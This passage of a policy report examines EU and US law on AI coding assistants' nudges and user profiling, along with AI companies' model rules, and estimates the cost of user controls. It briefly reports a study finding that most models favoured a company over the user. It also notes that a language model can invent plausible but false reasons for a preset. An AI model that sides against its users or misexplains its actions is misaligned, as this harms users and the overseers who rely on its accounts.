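The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This rule doesn't cover a reminder, because the developer makes the decision and the reminder has no such effect on her. It could apply to a score that determines who gets promoted. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the rule, so employers may need to check the text in force.

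The law also requires data protection by default. Unless someone changes the settings, a company may process only the personal data it needs for each purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who has access. An employer that switches on memory for everyone should be able to explain why each kind of entry is necessary, and the chance that an entry might improve suggestions later is a weak explanation.

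### Rules on deceptive screens

The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using designs that deceive or manipulate their users. An assistant that an employer licenses for its own staff is not an online platform, so the rule generally does not cover its nudges.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would extend the prohibition to every business with an online interface for consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would include a list of banned designs, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements. The Act is not yet law because the European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

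*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal covers dealings between businesses and consumers. It would protect a hobbyist who uses the coding assistant at home, but not a developer who uses it at work. It would also count continuing to use a service as a consumer decision, so vendors of personal subscriptions would need to take care with nudges that keep people using the product.

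In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive design under a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult.

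An honest encryption default at work is neither deceptive nor unfair, and the developer is not a consumer buying the product. A vendor's claim to employers that its assistant never changes security settings could be deceptive, however, if the assistant does change them. California's privacy law also covers employees' data, and it does not recognise consent that a company obtains through manipulative design.

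### AI companies' rules for their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Appeals to emotion must be accurate and relevant, and Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not turn it against its own users, for instance by having it create false urgency. Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

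The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the company's models from steering users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. It also requires models not to be sycophantic.

These documents state what the companies want, but models do not always comply. Wu and colleagues found that most models favoured a company over the user in many situations. The rules also apply to the model, while a separate program often times a warning or presets a box. The preset in the breach could have come from a few lines of ordinary code. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor to hold that program to the same standards, and to specify in the contract which version of the rules applies, since AI companies revise them.

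### Controls and what they cost

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft set out 18 recommendations, including explaining why a system acted, making it easy to dismiss or correct, and notifying users of changes. They had 49 designers look for examples of them in 20 products. This tested whether designers could apply the guidelines but did not measure whether following them makes work safer.

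The time that five such controls would take for the company's 300 developers can be estimated roughly:

| Control | Developers' time per year | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| A visible, editable user model | 200 hours, at ten minutes each per quarter | The assistant can't use inferences that the vendor can't put into words |
| A reason for each nudge | 50 hours, at five seconds for each of 36,000 warnings | The vendor has to record the real cause |
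| A one-step override | 17 hours, at ten seconds 20 times each | The assistant learns more slowly |
| A reset | Almost none | Useful preferences disappear along with wrong ones |
| Notice of changed behaviour | 110 hours, at 30 seconds a week | People may stop reading the notices |

The total is about 75 minutes per developer.

Few people will look for their user model in a menu, just as few of the developers in Koshchenko and colleagues' survey customised their tools. The assistant should show the relevant entry beside the setting it affects, with a button to delete it. It should take the reason for each nudge from the log, because a language model explaining a preset afterwards can produce a plausible reason unrelated to why the preset was chosen.

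An override should apply once unless the developer chooses otherwise. For style, she could choose "always". For certificate checks, the choices should be "this time" and "for this service until a set date". Microsoft's guidelines recommend both learning from behaviour and adapting cautiously. For security settings, caution should take priority. With this control, the February exception would have applied only to the test server.

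A reset should delete the user model and return every preset to the company's secure settings, but keep the separate record of security decisions. A reset can't easily remove what a vendor has already trained into a model's weights, which is another reason to keep users' security habits out of training data.

Notices should describe changes in what the assistant does, not every software update. Few developers would read a notice each time Cursor retrains Tab. They should hear immediately if the assistant starts hiding a type of warning or presetting a security option differently, but a weekly summary can cover other changes in its behavior.

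Logging every setting the developer opens takes little storage, but it greatly reduces her privacy because it also records how she works. The company can limit access to investigations of specific incidents and require a second person to approve each search. It should also let her see the same record, so that she can challenge an account of the breach that covers only her click.
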